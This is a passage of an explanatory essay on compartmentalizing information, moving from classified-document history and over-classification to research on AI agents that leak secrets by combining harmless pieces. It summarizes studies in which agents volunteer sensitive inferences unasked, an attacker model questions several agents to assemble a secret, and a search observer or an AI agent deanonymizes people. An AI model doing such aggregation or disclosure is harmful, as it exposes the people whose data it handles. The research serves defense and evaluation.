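Agencies haven't always trusted computers to enforce labels. Defense Department rules from the 1980s defined four operating modes for computers, based on what every user was entitled to see.

| Mode | Cleared for the highest level on the machine | Approved for every compartment on it | Needs to know everything on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | All users | All users | All users |
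| System high | All users | All users | Only some |
| Compartmented | All users | Only some | Only some |
| Multilevel | Only some | Only some | Only some |

A dedicated machine relies least on its software for security, because every user is allowed to see everything on it. It also costs the most, since each group needs its own. Some sites still bought separate computers for highly classified work because they didn't want to risk a leak, according to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*. At the other extreme, a multilevel machine has users who lack the clearance for some of its data, so a software failure could expose Top Secret files to someone with only a Secret clearance. Bell and LaPadula wrote their rules for this kind of machine.

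On a system-high machine, the operating system keeps users out of files they don't need, but it isn't trusted to track how sensitive each output is. All output therefore gets the label of the most sensitive information on the machine, including every compartment on the machine, until a person reviews it and approves a lower one. For example, if someone types a lunch menu on a Top Secret machine, the printout is labeled Top Secret until that review.

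An agent with one shared context is in much the same position. If the office agent has read both the payroll and the cleaning contract, everything it writes gets the label {payroll, contracts}, so even a one-line reply to the cleaning company has to wait for human review.

In other respects the agent is less safe than a system-high machine. Everyone with an account on such a machine is cleared for all of its data, but anyone can email the agent. The machine's operating system also keeps its users' files apart, while a model receives its whole context at once. However, the agent can do the equivalent of logging in at a lower level by starting a new context without the payroll and drafting the reply from the contract alone. A program can make that switch in seconds.

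### When past reading limits future reading

Bell and LaPadula's labels depend on who someone is, but some conflicts of interest depend on what a person has already read. A financial analyst may advise any one of several oil companies, but shouldn't advise one after seeing a competitor's private plans. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this practice into a formal model. Britain's rules on such barriers already had the force of law by then.

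The model puts all the files about one company into a dataset, and groups the datasets of competing companies into a conflict class. An analyst may open a file if it belongs to a company whose files she has already opened, or to a conflict class in which she has opened nothing. Suppose the firm advises Bank A, Oil Company A and Oil Company B. A new analyst can start with any of them. If she opens Oil Company A's files, she can no longer open Oil Company B's, but she can still open Bank A's, because a bank and an oil company don't compete. If she had started with Oil Company B, she would be unable to open Oil Company A's files instead.

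Restricting what the analyst can read isn't enough here either, because the analyst could copy Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's files, where a colleague who advises Bank A and Oil Company B would find them. So under the model, no one who can read one company's private information may write to another company's files. Information can circulate freely once someone has disguised it well enough to hide which company it came from.

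Taken literally, this rule bars an analyst who has read both Bank A's and Oil Company A's files from writing to either. Under the model, a firm that advises five competing car makers needs at least five analysts, and more if several analysts choose the same client.

Brewer and Nash argue that Bell and LaPadula's model can't represent the policy correctly. If an analyst falls ill and a manager wants a colleague to take over, the colleague's label doesn't show whether he has already read a competitor's files. Sandhu disagrees and shows how a lattice can enforce the policy by treating a person and the programs she runs as separate. She can then have one program that works only on the bank and another that works only on the oil company.

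That distinction suits agents well, because the wall can apply to each context separately. The firm could put outside mail and payroll in the same conflict class, so that a context that has opened one can't open the other. The office agent could look into the driver's overtime, but it would then need a new context to read the cleaning company's email. The firm would also have to apply the wall to the agent's memory, because a note about salaries saved in the first context and recalled in the second would put payroll data in the same context as a stranger's email.

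## How well have classified compartments worked?

Compartments have kept some important secrets for decades and have sometimes limited what a spy could steal. They also kept information from officials who could have used it before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and they did little to prevent several large leaks since then.

The public record probably makes compartments look worse than they are, though nobody can say by how much. A leak usually leads to an investigation and often to a trial, while a compartment that works produces no such event, and the agency has good reason not to advertise what it protected. No government has run the same secret program both with and without compartments, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed, even in cases that historians know well.

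### Secrets that stayed secret

One such case is Ultra, the intelligence Britain got from decrypted German messages in the Second World War. Thousands of people worked on it at Bletchley Park, and most knew little beyond their own part of the job. Special units delivered the results to a few commanders, who were not supposed to act on them unless the Germans could find some other explanation for the action. Before attacking a supply convoy, for example, the British might send a plane to fly within sight of it, so that the Germans would blame the plane. Germany kept using the broken ciphers until the end of the war, and most of the public first heard of Ultra in 1974.

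Compartments deserve only part of the credit for keeping the secret. German officers investigated several times whether their ciphers had been broken, but they were too confident in their cipher machines to believe it. The secret did reach Moscow, because John Cairncross, a Soviet agent who worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943, passed on decrypted messages. His job required access to them, and need-to-know limits can't stop leaks by people who need the information for their work.

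The argument for limiting access is most persuasive for human sources, because a leak can get them killed. In 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling the KGB the names of Soviet officials who secretly worked for the United States, and the Soviet Union executed at least ten of them. His job as head of the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations gave him access to nearly all of the cases. As the losses mounted, the CIA put its new Soviet cases into a much smaller compartment in 1986, and those sources appear to have survived. The compartment may have protected them, but Ames transferred to Rome the same year and would have lost much of his access anyway.

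Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why agencies keep such lists short. Suppose each person who knows a source's name has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in any year. If ten people know the name, the chance of at least one leak is about 1%. If 1,000 people know it, the chance is about 63%. Sources may also need protection for the rest of their lives, and over 20 years even the ten-person list has about an 18% chance of leaking.

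This is a strong reason to restrict a source's name, but a weaker one to restrict what the source reported. Far more people can use the report than the name, and an agency can often rewrite the report so that it doesn't point back to the source. Early in the war, the British disguised decrypted messages as reports from a fictional agent called Boniface.

### Too little sharing before September 11

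The 9/11 Commission's *How to Do It?* (2004), the last chapter of the official American report on the attacks, describes several ways useful information failed to reach people who needed it. In January 2000 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al-Hazmi, one of the future hijackers. Other agencies could have requested it, but none did. In other cases an agency distributed its information only through a compartmented channel, or was asked for information it couldn't share.

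The Commission objected to need-to-know mainly because it assumes someone can tell in advance who will need the information. Often nobody can. The NSA analyst who holds an intercepted message doesn't know what an FBI agent in another city is investigating, and the FBI agent doesn't know the message exists, so neither can make the case for sharing it. The Commission warned that specialists may never ask the right question unless they can first find the clues that would prompt it. The office agent from the earlier example has the same problem, because nothing in a question about a cleaning contract indicates that the manager's calendar matters.

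The assumption is more reasonable when the work is predictable. The Commission acknowledged that during the Cold War, agencies could count Soviet tanks and missiles separately and send one another finished reports, because the threats developed over years. A terrorist plot might leave a few traces in the files of several agencies, and no one would know which mattered until someone put them together.

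The Commission proposed keeping need-to-know restrictions but applying them mainly to the details in a report. Officers would separate the facts from the sources and methods behind them, and open the report with the version that the most people could read. Anyone who needed more detail could request it. The network's rules would determine whether they got it, and a log would record who had looked at what. Agencies would keep their own databases, but staff at other agencies could search them. More people would then learn that further details existed and could be requested.

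The design would not have solved everything, because some of the barriers before September 11 existed mainly in people's minds. In August 2001 the FBI was looking for Khalid al-Mihdhar, another future hijacker, who was already in the United States. An FBI analyst told a criminal investigator in New York that he couldn't join the search because of "the wall", the rules that separated intelligence work from criminal cases. Attorney General John Ashcroft later blamed the failure to share information on 1995 Justice Department memos.

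A Commission staff study by Barbara Grewe rejected that explanation. The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns against excessive secrecy, summarized the study after its belated release. Grewe found no legal reason why officials could not have shared the information. The 1995 policies did not apply to information from the CIA and the NSA, but officials had widely misunderstood the rules and shared much less than the rules allowed. This is more troubling in some ways, because it means a restriction can do harm well beyond the cases it was meant to cover. People who aren't sure whether they may share something can always refuse, and complicated rules leave more people unsure.

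The Commission itself thought "information sharing" was too narrow a description of what went wrong. In the cases it examined, nobody was firmly in charge, able to draw on intelligence from any agency and make sure someone followed it up. Its account also benefits from hindsight. An analyst in 2001 with access to every agency's files would have had to find the reports that mattered among thousands of false leads, without knowing who the hijackers would be. After the attacks, agencies circulated almost every threat they heard of, however dubious, and the Commission observed that this had made the work harder to coordinate.

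### Three leaks from the inside

Agencies opened more of their files to one another after September 11, and one of the largest leaks in American history followed. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave about 250,000 State Department cables and several hundred thousand military reports to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. The State Department had made the cables available on SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for Secret information, partly to meet the new demand for sharing, and hundreds of thousands of people could use that network. Manning's job was to study armed groups in Iraq, but she could open cables from embassies all over the world, including one about a banking dispute in Iceland that was the first WikiLeaks published.

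No compartment kept Manning from the cables. Everyone on SIPRNet was eligible to see Secret information, and need-to-know depended on users' own restraint. The boundary between networks may still have limited the damage, since SIPRNet does not carry Top Secret files and none of the leaked cables was Top Secret. But Manning also had access to a Top Secret network, so the boundary only partly explains why no Top Secret cables leaked.

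The State Department responded by cutting SIPRNet off from its cable database, which protected the cables but also denied them to everyone who had been using them properly. The Defense Department disabled copying to removable disks on most SIPRNet computers, because Manning had carried the files out on a CD. People could still read files but had a harder time taking them away. OpenAI similarly tries to control what leaves an agent while keeping its access broad. A 2011 order from President Obama set up a steering committee on sharing and protecting classified information, along with a task force on insider threats.

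Edward Snowden's leak shows why compartments are not enough when someone has to maintain the computers that hold the files. In 2013 Snowden, a contractor who maintained systems at an NSA site in Hawaii, gave journalists a large collection of Top Secret files about the agency's surveillance. The NSA had compartments, but system administrators need broad access to move, copy and repair files. Agency officials said his duties had included moving sensitive documents to a safer part of the network, which gave him an excuse to handle them. The NSA also told Congress in a 2014 memo that Snowden had captured a password a colleague typed at his computer and used it to get greater access. Snowden has denied stealing passwords. In 2016 the House intelligence committee put the number of documents he removed at 1.5 million, a figure his defenders dispute.

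The compartments existed, but Snowden could get around them. The NSA announced afterwards that administrators would have to work in pairs when they handled sensitive data. It also planned to have far fewer administrators, but in 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not meaningfully reduced the number of people with administrator privileges. An AI agent that manages other agents' files and passwords would be in a similar position to Snowden's, and someone could also hijack it.

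In the third case, the rules were adequate but the people responsible for enforcing them did not do so. Jack Teixeira, a computer technician at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts, shared classified information, much of it about the war in Ukraine, in Discord chat groups from 2022 until his arrest in April 2023. He had a Top Secret clearance and access to compartmented intelligence because he maintained the systems that carried it, but his work did not require him to read it.

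According to the Air Force inspector general's investigation, his colleagues saw him taking notes on intelligence and looking at material unrelated to his job. Supervisors told him to stop but didn't take away his access, and some people didn't tell security officials because they feared an overreaction. The unit had also given its technicians intelligence briefings to help them understand why their work mattered. The investigators concluded that these briefings went beyond what the technicians needed and made it less clear when anyone should question a colleague's need to know. They thought prompt reporting could have shortened the leak by several months.

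Narrower compartments would have helped most against Manning. They would have helped less against Snowden unless they also kept administrators out, and little against Teixeira unless a computer had enforced them. In Teixeira's Air National Guard unit, enforcing need-to-know meant reporting a coworker, which people dislike doing. A program can check an agent's permissions without anyone having to report a coworker, but someone still has to decide what the agent needs.

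All three also kept copying or looking things up for months, so a good alarm for unusual reading might have caught them without restricting anyone else. The audit logs the Commission proposed would have supplied the records it needed. Such an alarm is less useful against a hijacked agent, which could take the data within minutes.

### Why officials classify too much

A compartment can also fail by holding information that doesn't belong in it. Over-classification means restricting information more tightly, or for longer, than the harm from its disclosure warrants. Officials over-classify even when they are honest and careful, because little of the resulting harm falls on them.

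Suppose an official is deciding whether to classify a paragraph. Releasing it has a 1% chance of causing harm worth 100, so the expected harm is 1. Colleagues in other agencies would gain 5 from reading it. (The numbers are again invented.) The official should release it. But the official gets none of that benefit and may lose their career if the harm occurs, so the safe choice for them is to classify the paragraph.

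According to the 9/11 Commission, officials risk criminal, civil or internal penalties for sharing too much information but no penalty for sharing too little. The Commission also said that sharing brings few rewards and that nobody has to bear the long-term consequences of over-classifying. Under Obama's executive order, officials should leave doubtful cases unclassified, but the fear of prosecution influences them more. People who label a firm's data for an AI agent may face similar incentives.

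Each mistake can also spread, because anyone who reuses classified information has to copy its markings. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, a reform proposal from September 2026, gives the last government-wide counts. In 2017 there were 58,501 original classification decisions and about 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 for each original. Nobody has published such totals since, because the agencies' data was too poor and inconsistent to be useful.

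Many of the guides used for derivative classification decisions are poor. Inspectors examined nine for the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) and found that eight were deficient in some way. Two did not give the classification level for each item of information. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or were so vague that they left the decision to the reader. A cautious reader will probably then classify the information. At one agency, none of the employees the inspectors interviewed used the guide or even knew it existed.

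The office also counted 1,661 grants of authority to classify new information, nearly all at the Secret or Top Secret level, and judged that many holders did not need it. At one agency, four people had this authority but had made no decision to classify or declassify anything in almost 15 years. This is a small failure of least privilege in the system that is supposed to be the model for it. Unused authority does no harm by itself, but it suggests that agencies find it easier to grant permissions than to take them back.

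The office's inspectors reviewed 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. Most of the problems that the office describes were in the markings. The most common was citing "multiple sources" without listing them, which makes it hard for a later reviewer to tell which parts of the document are still secret. Other documents had the wrong period of classification or named the wrong authority for it. The 34% shows how often people get the routine parts of labeling wrong, even with training. It is not a rate of over-classification, because the office did not publish a separate count of documents classified at too high or too low a level, though inspectors checked for this too.

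Appeals provide more direct evidence. If an agency refuses a request to declassify a document, the requester can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), whose members come from several departments. ISCAP (2019) reported that, of the 3,168 documents it had decided on since 1996, it upheld the agency completely for 25%, released 43% in part and released 32% in full. In fiscal 2024 it decided on 33 documents and released 20 in full and 6 in part, including a set about American involvement in Laos in 1961 that agencies had kept entirely classified.

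Those numbers can't be applied to classified documents in general, because people don't appeal at random. They ask for documents that they expect to be interesting and releasable, and go on appealing only if they think they have a chance. Many of the documents are also old, and a decision that was right in 1961 can be wrong sixty years later. The main exception is information about intelligence sources. In 2026 the panel upheld the classification of an entire telegram from 1963 because it concerned human intelligence, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)*, a running record of the panel's decisions.

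Most people who appeal wait a long time for an answer. The number of waiting appeals rose from 221 in 2010 to 1,286 in 2019, while the number the panel decided each year fell from 49 to 24. In 2024 it decided 14 and closed another 44 without a ruling. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take about 20 years, even with no new appeals. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) announced new procedures in August, when more than 1,200 appeals were still waiting. More than half were there because an agency had missed a deadline for its own decision. A document stays classified during these delays, so an agency that wants to keep it secret has no incentive to act quickly.

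Classification can slow intelligence sharing and costs money, but nobody has measured either effect well. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (May 2026) describes a discussion between board members and the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) about how chronic over-classification slows the sharing of intelligence about countries such as China and Russia, but it does not estimate how often this happens or how much harm it does. Spending is also uncertain. Agencies reported $1.5 billion for security clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and ISOO could not tell whether the drop between 2021 and 2023 reflected lower spending or different accounting.

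The Board gives September 11 as an example. When it published the report, agencies were still withholding a 7,000-word summary of presidential briefings on al-Qaeda from the three years before the attacks, and transcripts of seventeen interviews with officials and experts. The 9/11 Commission had created these records and wanted the public to see them. The appeals panel released newly declassified records about the attacks in September 2026, for the 25th anniversary.

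A March 2025 executive order against "information silos" required agencies to review whether their policies led to unnecessary classification, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2025) submitted its review that June. But a self-review doesn't change the incentives to over-classify. To change them, the Knight First Amendment Institute proposes financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually over-classify and awards for staff who successfully challenge a classification. It would also require each agency to spend an amount equal to 10% of its classification costs on declassification, which would make secrecy more expensive for the agency that imposes it.

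Penalties might make officials too reluctant to classify things that really are dangerous, and that risk isn't worth taking where a source's life is at stake. Awards seem safer, because someone else still decides whether the challenge is right. They would also give people who work with classified documents every day more reason to object to mistakes, which they are well placed to notice. The order already lets them object, but only one such challenge reached the appeals panel in 2024, from someone at the NSA. The panel agreed with the agency that the information was classified, but told it to mark in more detail which parts were.

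## Can harmless pieces of information add up to a secret?

Aggregation means combining individually harmless items into something sensitive. Judges and intelligence officers usually call it the mosaic effect. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's well-known finding that a ZIP code, a date of birth and a gender are together enough to single out 87% of Americans, even though thousands of people may share any one of those details. This is a problem for compartments, because the people who set them up usually judge how sensitive each item is on its own.

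### The keystone principle

American officials have argued for decades about whether a list of unclassified facts can be a secret. Arvin Quist, a specialist in classification, sets out the dispute in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a book chapter that is essentially his 1992 article. He starts from the "keystone principle" of the Department of Energy, which looks after nuclear weapons secrets. The principle forbids dividing a secret so that every part of it is unclassified. If someone cuts up a secret photograph like a jigsaw puzzle, at least one piece has to stay classified, because otherwise anyone could collect the pieces and reassemble the picture.

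Quist concludes that a plain list of unclassified items should be unclassified too. If the list reveals a secret, someone had mistakenly left a crucial item unclassified. The Atomic Energy Commission discussed such a case in 1959. One shipping record might show too little material to matter, but enough of them together would reveal an important total. The Commission's remedy was to classify enough of the records that nobody could work out the total from the rest.

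He also argues, on practical grounds, that classifying the list doesn't stop an adversary from gathering the items independently. Classification still costs money, and people take real secrets less seriously when they see officials guarding something anyone could find.

Quist's last argument is arithmetical. Releasing an unclassified item does 0 damage, so releasing any number of them does 0 damage. If a Confidential item does 1 unit of damage and a Secret item does 100, then a hundred different Confidential items deserve a Secret label. Quist admits that this second result would be hard to apply in practice. Someone cleared only for Confidential material could read one report with 60 such items and another with 50 others, and would know something Secret without having broken any rule. The argument also depends on damage adding up item by item, which the other side denies.

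The Defense Department has held that a compilation can occasionally reveal an "added factor", which is information that nobody can see in the separate items. Some government guides on communications security left individual inventory reports unclassified but classified any "substantially complete" list of the equipment at a site. Quist asks whether "substantially complete" means 75% of the equipment or 99%.

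He illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle from a 1982 article by E. Smith. Suppose the location of one American missile silo is unclassified, but the locations of all 500 together are secret. If a list of 499 is unclassified, the secret is hardly worth keeping. But if a list of 23 is secret, someone who already knows 22 of the locations could commit an offense by seeing another silo from a car window.

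Under the keystone principle, officials would decide how many silo locations an enemy could learn without serious harm, say 100, and classify the other 400 individually. Because the silos are much alike, the choice of which 400 to classify would be arbitrary, and each classified location would look over-classified to anyone who saw it alone.

American courts have ruled both ways on this question. For several years the Defense Department published indexes of its technical reports, whose titles were unclassified even when the reports were secret. It then began classifying the indexes because they showed where military research was heading. Someone requested one under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for federal records. In 1976 a court ordered the department to release every unclassified entry, and since every title was unclassified, the department released the whole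 index. The court never decided whether the index had been properly classified.

In a 1982 case, a reporter asked for the Army's resource ratings of its 168 major combat units. An Army regulation described the ratings of a single unit as unclassified. The trial judge ordered the release of all the ratings, partly because different people could each have asked for one unit's ratings. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt early. An appeals court sided with the Army, largely out of deference to its generals.

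Quist is persuasive about facts that are already public, because classifying a list of them cannot make them secret again. But he makes an exception for compilations to which an expert has added something, for instance by picking out the reliable reports or commenting on them. An AI agent's answers are often of that kind, as when it searches 10,000 emails and returns the four that matter.

### A claim that is hard to check

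The legal scholar David Pozen, in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), calls the mosaic theory "essentially valid" but argues that the government has applied it in ways nobody can falsify. An official can say that a seemingly harmless document would help some foreign analyst work out a secret. The person requesting the document can't test that claim without knowing what else the analyst has, and the official won't say. Agencies began using the theory more aggressively after September 11, 2001, and Pozen wants judges to examine such claims more closely, against the precedents. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, says the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that people usually offer it as an argument for doing something.

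The FBI once tried to test whether harmless records could reveal secrets when combined. *Ryan Noah Shapiro, Appellant v. United States Department of Justice, Appellee*, a 2019 appeals court opinion on FindLaw, recounts that FBI director William Webster described the test, called "Operation Mosaic", in a 1982 article. He warned that people requesting records could combine harmless-looking ones with later releases, or with what they already knew, and expose informants or investigations. Decades later, a researcher requested the files on the test. The court found that the FBI hadn't adequately explained why certain files didn't match his request or how it knew that others no longer existed.

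A firm could misuse the theory in the same way, since a cautious manager can always imagine a combination that makes a record dangerous. A fair test is to make the manager name the other pieces of information and what someone could conclude from the combination, at least to a reviewer both sides trust.

### A secret split in two

A small example shows that pieces of information that are harmless separately can together reveal an entire secret. Suppose the secret is whether the twenty-person firm is about to move, and an outsider thinks moving and staying are equally likely. The owner flips a coin and writes the result, as 0 or 1, on card A. On card B she writes the same number if the firm is staying and the other number if it is moving.

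| Secret | Card A | Card B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (staying) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (staying) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (moving) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (moving) | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely. Someone who finds card B with a 1 on it knows that the second or third row is correct. The firm is staying in one of them and moving in the other, so the odds are still even. Someone with both cards can tell whether the firm is moving by checking whether they match.

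Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The *mutual information* I(S; A) is the number of bits that A reveals about the secret S. Here:

I(S; A) = 0 and I(S; B) = 0, but I(S; A, B) = 1.

Both cards would pass a rule that no document may reveal more than a hundredth of a bit, yet together they would reveal the secret. Limiting what each document reveals therefore doesn't limit what the documents reveal in combination. The owner could split the entire payroll file this way, one bit at a time, and each half would look like random noise. She could also split a secret across ten cards so that any nine of them reveal nothing.

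The keystone principle still holds, because the owner only has to lock up one of the cards. Either will do, but she couldn't tell which one is sensitive by inspecting them. Quist's arithmetic fails, because two releases that are harmless separately can do all the damage together.

A standard identity shows where the missing bit comes from:

I(S; A, B) = I(S; A) + I(S; B | A).

The last term is what card B reveals to someone who already has card A, here the full bit. How much a piece of information reveals depends on what the recipient already has, so a check that ignores earlier releases can't measure it. Unlike these cards, ordinary facts usually each reveal a little on their own and the rest when combined.

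### One agent with all the pieces

An agent with broad access can combine harmless details into a secret even when there is no attacker. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an employee who asks an assistant to prepare the week's expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge on the bank statement, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the lunch guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about whether noncompete agreements are valid. It then writes a report for the employee's manager that mentions the apparent job hunt.

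Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 such tasks. Each has a sensitive conclusion that no single tool result supports but that two to five results support together. The model receives descriptions of six tools, chooses some of them, and writes an answer from their stored results. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. Telling them to be careful helped only slightly. The results show that models will readily disclose such conclusions unasked, but not how often this happens in real offices, because the tasks are artificial and were designed to elicit these disclosures.

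Splitting the tools among several agents would help here only if each agent trimmed what it passed on, because every necessary tool result in these tasks contains both something the job requires and a piece of the secret. A contacts agent could report that the lunch guest was a business contact and leave out the employer. If it forwards the whole contact card, the coordinating agent can still infer the secret.

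The pieces can also arrive months apart. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. In a later session, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counseling program at a particular clinic. When the user asks for a packing list for the next appointment, the agent might mention the counseling. No filter could have caught this when the agent saved the date, because the other facts had not yet come up.

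Yang and colleagues wrote 288 such histories and ran them through six memory systems. A fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, then answered an ordinary request three times, after being told not to volunteer private facts the task didn't need. A case counted as a leak if at least two of the answers connected the right person to the service, the place and the date. With retrieved memories, the model leaked in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. It leaked in 22.9% of cases with the complete history in its context, and in none with no history.

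Less information in the context therefore meant fewer leaks overall, but a memory system can also bring the pieces together. Of the 40 cases that leaked with one such system, A-Mem, 15 did not leak when the model had the complete history. Some of that may be chance, but a few retrieved notes side by side could well make a connection more obvious than a long transcript would.

### Pieces held by different agents

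Compartments would prevent one agent from making these connections, but an outsider can still question each agent and combine the answers. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested this in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, using 119 scenarios in which several agents each hold one table. In one example, one table links customer numbers to names, another links customer numbers to purchases, and a third uses insurance claims to link products to health conditions. An attacker who questions all the agents can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is checking himself for one.

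The attacker was also a model, Qwen3-32B, and the researchers gave it a correct plan for which questions to ask. They also ran harmless versions in which the questioner could properly know the combined answer. These versions matter because an agent could protect every secret by refusing everything, but it would be useless.

The study compared two main defenses with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In the "theory of mind" defense, each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and is trying to find out, then decides how to answer. In the consensus defense, the agents share their records of past questions and answers, but not their private tables, and vote on each request. A single vote against a request blocks it.

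| Model answering | Defense | Secrets protected | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning only | 31.1% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Theory of mind | 88.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Consensus | 86.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning only | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Theory of mind | 96.6% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Consensus | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning only | 70.5% | 63.6% |
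| GPT-5 | Theory of mind | 94.2% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5 | Consensus | 88.0% | 66.3% |

Guessing at the questioner's motives protected the most secrets, but it reduced useful answers from Qwen and Gemini by 12 or 13 points. The consensus defense protected nearly as many secrets without reducing useful answers compared with plain reasoning. Still, even with the best combination of model and defense, the agents both protected the secret and answered the matching harmless question in only 61.8% of pairs.

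It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the pooled records. In another test, a single agent voted several times and blocked a request if any vote was against it. With Qwen, this protected 97.1% of the secrets without pooling, but only 57.4% of the harmless questions were answered. Pooling may therefore help mainly by letting more harmless questions through. Giving each agent a history of past queries, without a vote, raised GPT-5's protection from 75.9% to 92.1% but slightly lowered Qwen's. A history only helps a model that can reason about it, so stronger models than these, which are all from 2025, would probably make better use of it.

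Agents can also combine secrets by passing work down a line. Suppose each of N agents has its own secret and passes the next agent an output that reveals at most ε about that secret. Asif and Amiri (2026) prove in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that if the secrets are independent, and each agent learns about earlier secrets only through the message it receives, the last output reveals at most (2ᴺ − 1)ε about all the secrets together.

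The doubling comes from the same effect as in the two cards. An agent's output can mix its own secret with an earlier one. The output then reveals little about the agent's secret by itself, but a lot to someone who knows the earlier secret. Each agent can therefore add up to ε plus the amount earlier agents have already leaked. If Uᵢ is the total leaked after agent i, then Uᵢ ≤ 2Uᵢ₋₁ + ε, which gives upper bounds of ε, 3ε, 7ε, 15ε and 31ε for chains of one to five agents. Leaks early in the chain matter most because every later agent can double them.

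This is a ceiling, and real chains may leak far less. In tests on medical questions with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the average leak per agent roughly doubled, from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five, while the ceiling rises about tenfold. These figures don't test the formula directly, because they are averages across the agents rather than measurements of the final output. Asif and Amiri then trained the agents to keep their secrets out of their messages, which cut the averages to 0.06 and 0.14 but lowered the share of correct answers by about six percentage points.

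The limit covers only someone who sees the last output. It doesn't apply to Patil and colleagues' attacker, who collects answers from several agents.

### What an agent's searches reveal

An outsider may not even need to ask questions. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer research questions using both private company documents and the public web. It imagines a spy who sees only the web searches, as a search provider or a browser extension might. In one example, an agent searches twice for material on the 2020 traffic growth of an invented retailer, Lee's Market, then searches for something else involving the figure 15%. The spy can infer that the retailer's online traffic grew 15% that year, a number from an internal document.

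The benchmark has 1,001 tasks, each a chain of questions in which each answer leads to the next question. Another model plays the spy, and a task counts as a leak if the spy gets any private fact at least partly right. The table shows results for a small model, Qwen3-4B, before and after two kinds of training.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Chains fully solved | Tasks with a leak | Web searches per task |
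|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained for performance only | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained for performance and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

Training the model to do better research made it leak more, partly because it searched more. The privacy training nearly eliminated the leaks and lowered performance by about one point. Instructing the original model to be careful had only reduced the leak rate to 25.5%. With privacy training, the model learned to write vaguer searches, and the share that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%.

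The privacy training penalized the model for what a batch of searches revealed by itself and for how much the batch added to what the earlier searches had revealed. The second amount is a rough estimate of the last term in the equation for the two cards.

The model that played the spy had also supplied the examples for the privacy training, so the trained agent might have learned to fool that model in particular. Gurung and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 100 tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 as the spy. It found more leaks from every version of the agent, but the order was the same: 52.0% for the original, 75.7% after performance training and 14.3% after privacy training. The documents came from only three invented companies, and the spy saw every search for one task in order. A real observer might see only some of the searches, mixed with other people's.

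Splitting the work between an agent that reads private files and another that searches the web wouldn't prevent this. The searches depend on what is in the files, so the reading agent has to pass some information about the files' contents to the searching agent.

### What compartments can't stop

Suppose the firm is moving, the owner hasn't told the staff, and each of the office's agents may answer outsiders directly. The cleaning company asks whether to renew its contract past June, and the contracts agent says no. A courier asks where to deliver in July, and the mail agent says the address isn't settled. A salesman asks for a meeting, and the calendar agent tells him the owner spends her Tuesdays in another city. Each agent has used only its own records and given a reasonable reply, but a competitor who gets hold of all three replies can guess that the firm is moving to that city around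 July.

The compartments still keep a hijacked calendar agent from working out the secret by itself, but they don't protect against someone who patiently collects the answers.

Piecing together scattered facts used to take a lot of patient work. Quist considered a rule that would classify a compilation just because it had taken a great deal of work, and rejected it. Whatever protection that work once gave is disappearing. Lermen and colleagues removed the links and other direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn pages. An AI agent with web search then correctly identified 226 of them and got 25 wrong, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. People who link their accounts aren't trying to hide, so most anonymous users would be harder to find. Even so, an attacker can now try to identify thousands of people instead of having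 to choose a few.

### Query budgets

One remedy is a budget that caps how much an agent may reveal. In *PlanTwin*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one for people who use a cloud model to plan work on private files. A program on the user's computer sends the model an abstract outline of the files, keeps a running total of how much it has revealed about each one, and enforces a limit. In 60 tasks with four cloud models, none of the sensitive items reached the cloud, and the whole system reduced the plans' usefulness by less than 2.2%.

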